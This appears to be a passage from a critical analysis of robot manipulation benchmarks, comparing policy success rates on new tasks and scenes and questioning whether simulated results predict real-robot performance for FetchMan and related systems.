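The best policy succeeded in 80.2% of trials on tasks it had trained on and 25.2% on new tasks in familiar scenes. When the scenes were also new, no policy exceeded 15.5%. Those tasks were new too, so the low scores can't be attributed to the scenes alone. DM0.5, which scored 15.5%, had scored only 16.6% on new tasks in familiar scenes, so most of its drop occurred when only the tasks were new.

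FetchMan's real-world test is the reverse, a familiar task in new rooms, so its 73% doesn't show that it generalizes better than these 12 policies. The suite has only 13 scenes, so it also can't test FetchMan's central idea, that training in a very large number of rooms prepares a robot for new ones. It would be much more informative to train one of the 12 policies on a single task in thousands of houses and then test it in new houses.

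Another *LocoManiLab* test kept the tasks the same but varied the textures, lighting and cameras in familiar scenes and added extra objects. The policy that had been best on familiar tasks fell from 85.2% to 70.5% on tasks with one skill, and from 75.1% to 39.5% on tasks with several. Visual changes may do more harm on longer tasks because the robot has more chances to make a mistake. FetchMan's domain randomization should help with such visual changes.

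The controller also affects success. When Wang and colleagues combined two of the policies with five controllers, success ranged from about 5% to 79%, depending on the combination and the type of task. The systems in the table above do not all use the same controller, so part of the difference between their success rates may come from the controllers rather than from how the policies learned.

Three policies ranked in the same order on average in simulation and on the real robot, which the team takes as support for testing in simulation. This evidence is weak because three policies would fall in the same order by chance one time in six, and second and third place on the real robot were only two successes apart in 30 trials. On the cup-carrying task, the order of those two was reversed.

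The researchers also retrained the policies on real demonstrations before the real tests. The comparison therefore shows that a network design that works well in simulation may also work well in reality. It doesn't show that a policy trained in simulation will transfer to reality, which FetchMan's two altered versions failed to do.

*Zero-HLM* includes a more relevant comparison, because it tested the same trained policies in simulation and on a real robot. On the banana task in simulation, the policy trained on simulated data succeeded in 39 of 100 trials, against 31 for the one trained on real data. On the real robot, the policy trained on real data succeeded in eight of 20 trials, against seven for the one trained on simulated data. A difference of one success is too small to establish that the order changed. But a simulated test could well favour a policy trained on the same kind of images,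 and this would also affect FetchMan-Bench if other groups used it to compare FetchMan with policies trained on real data.
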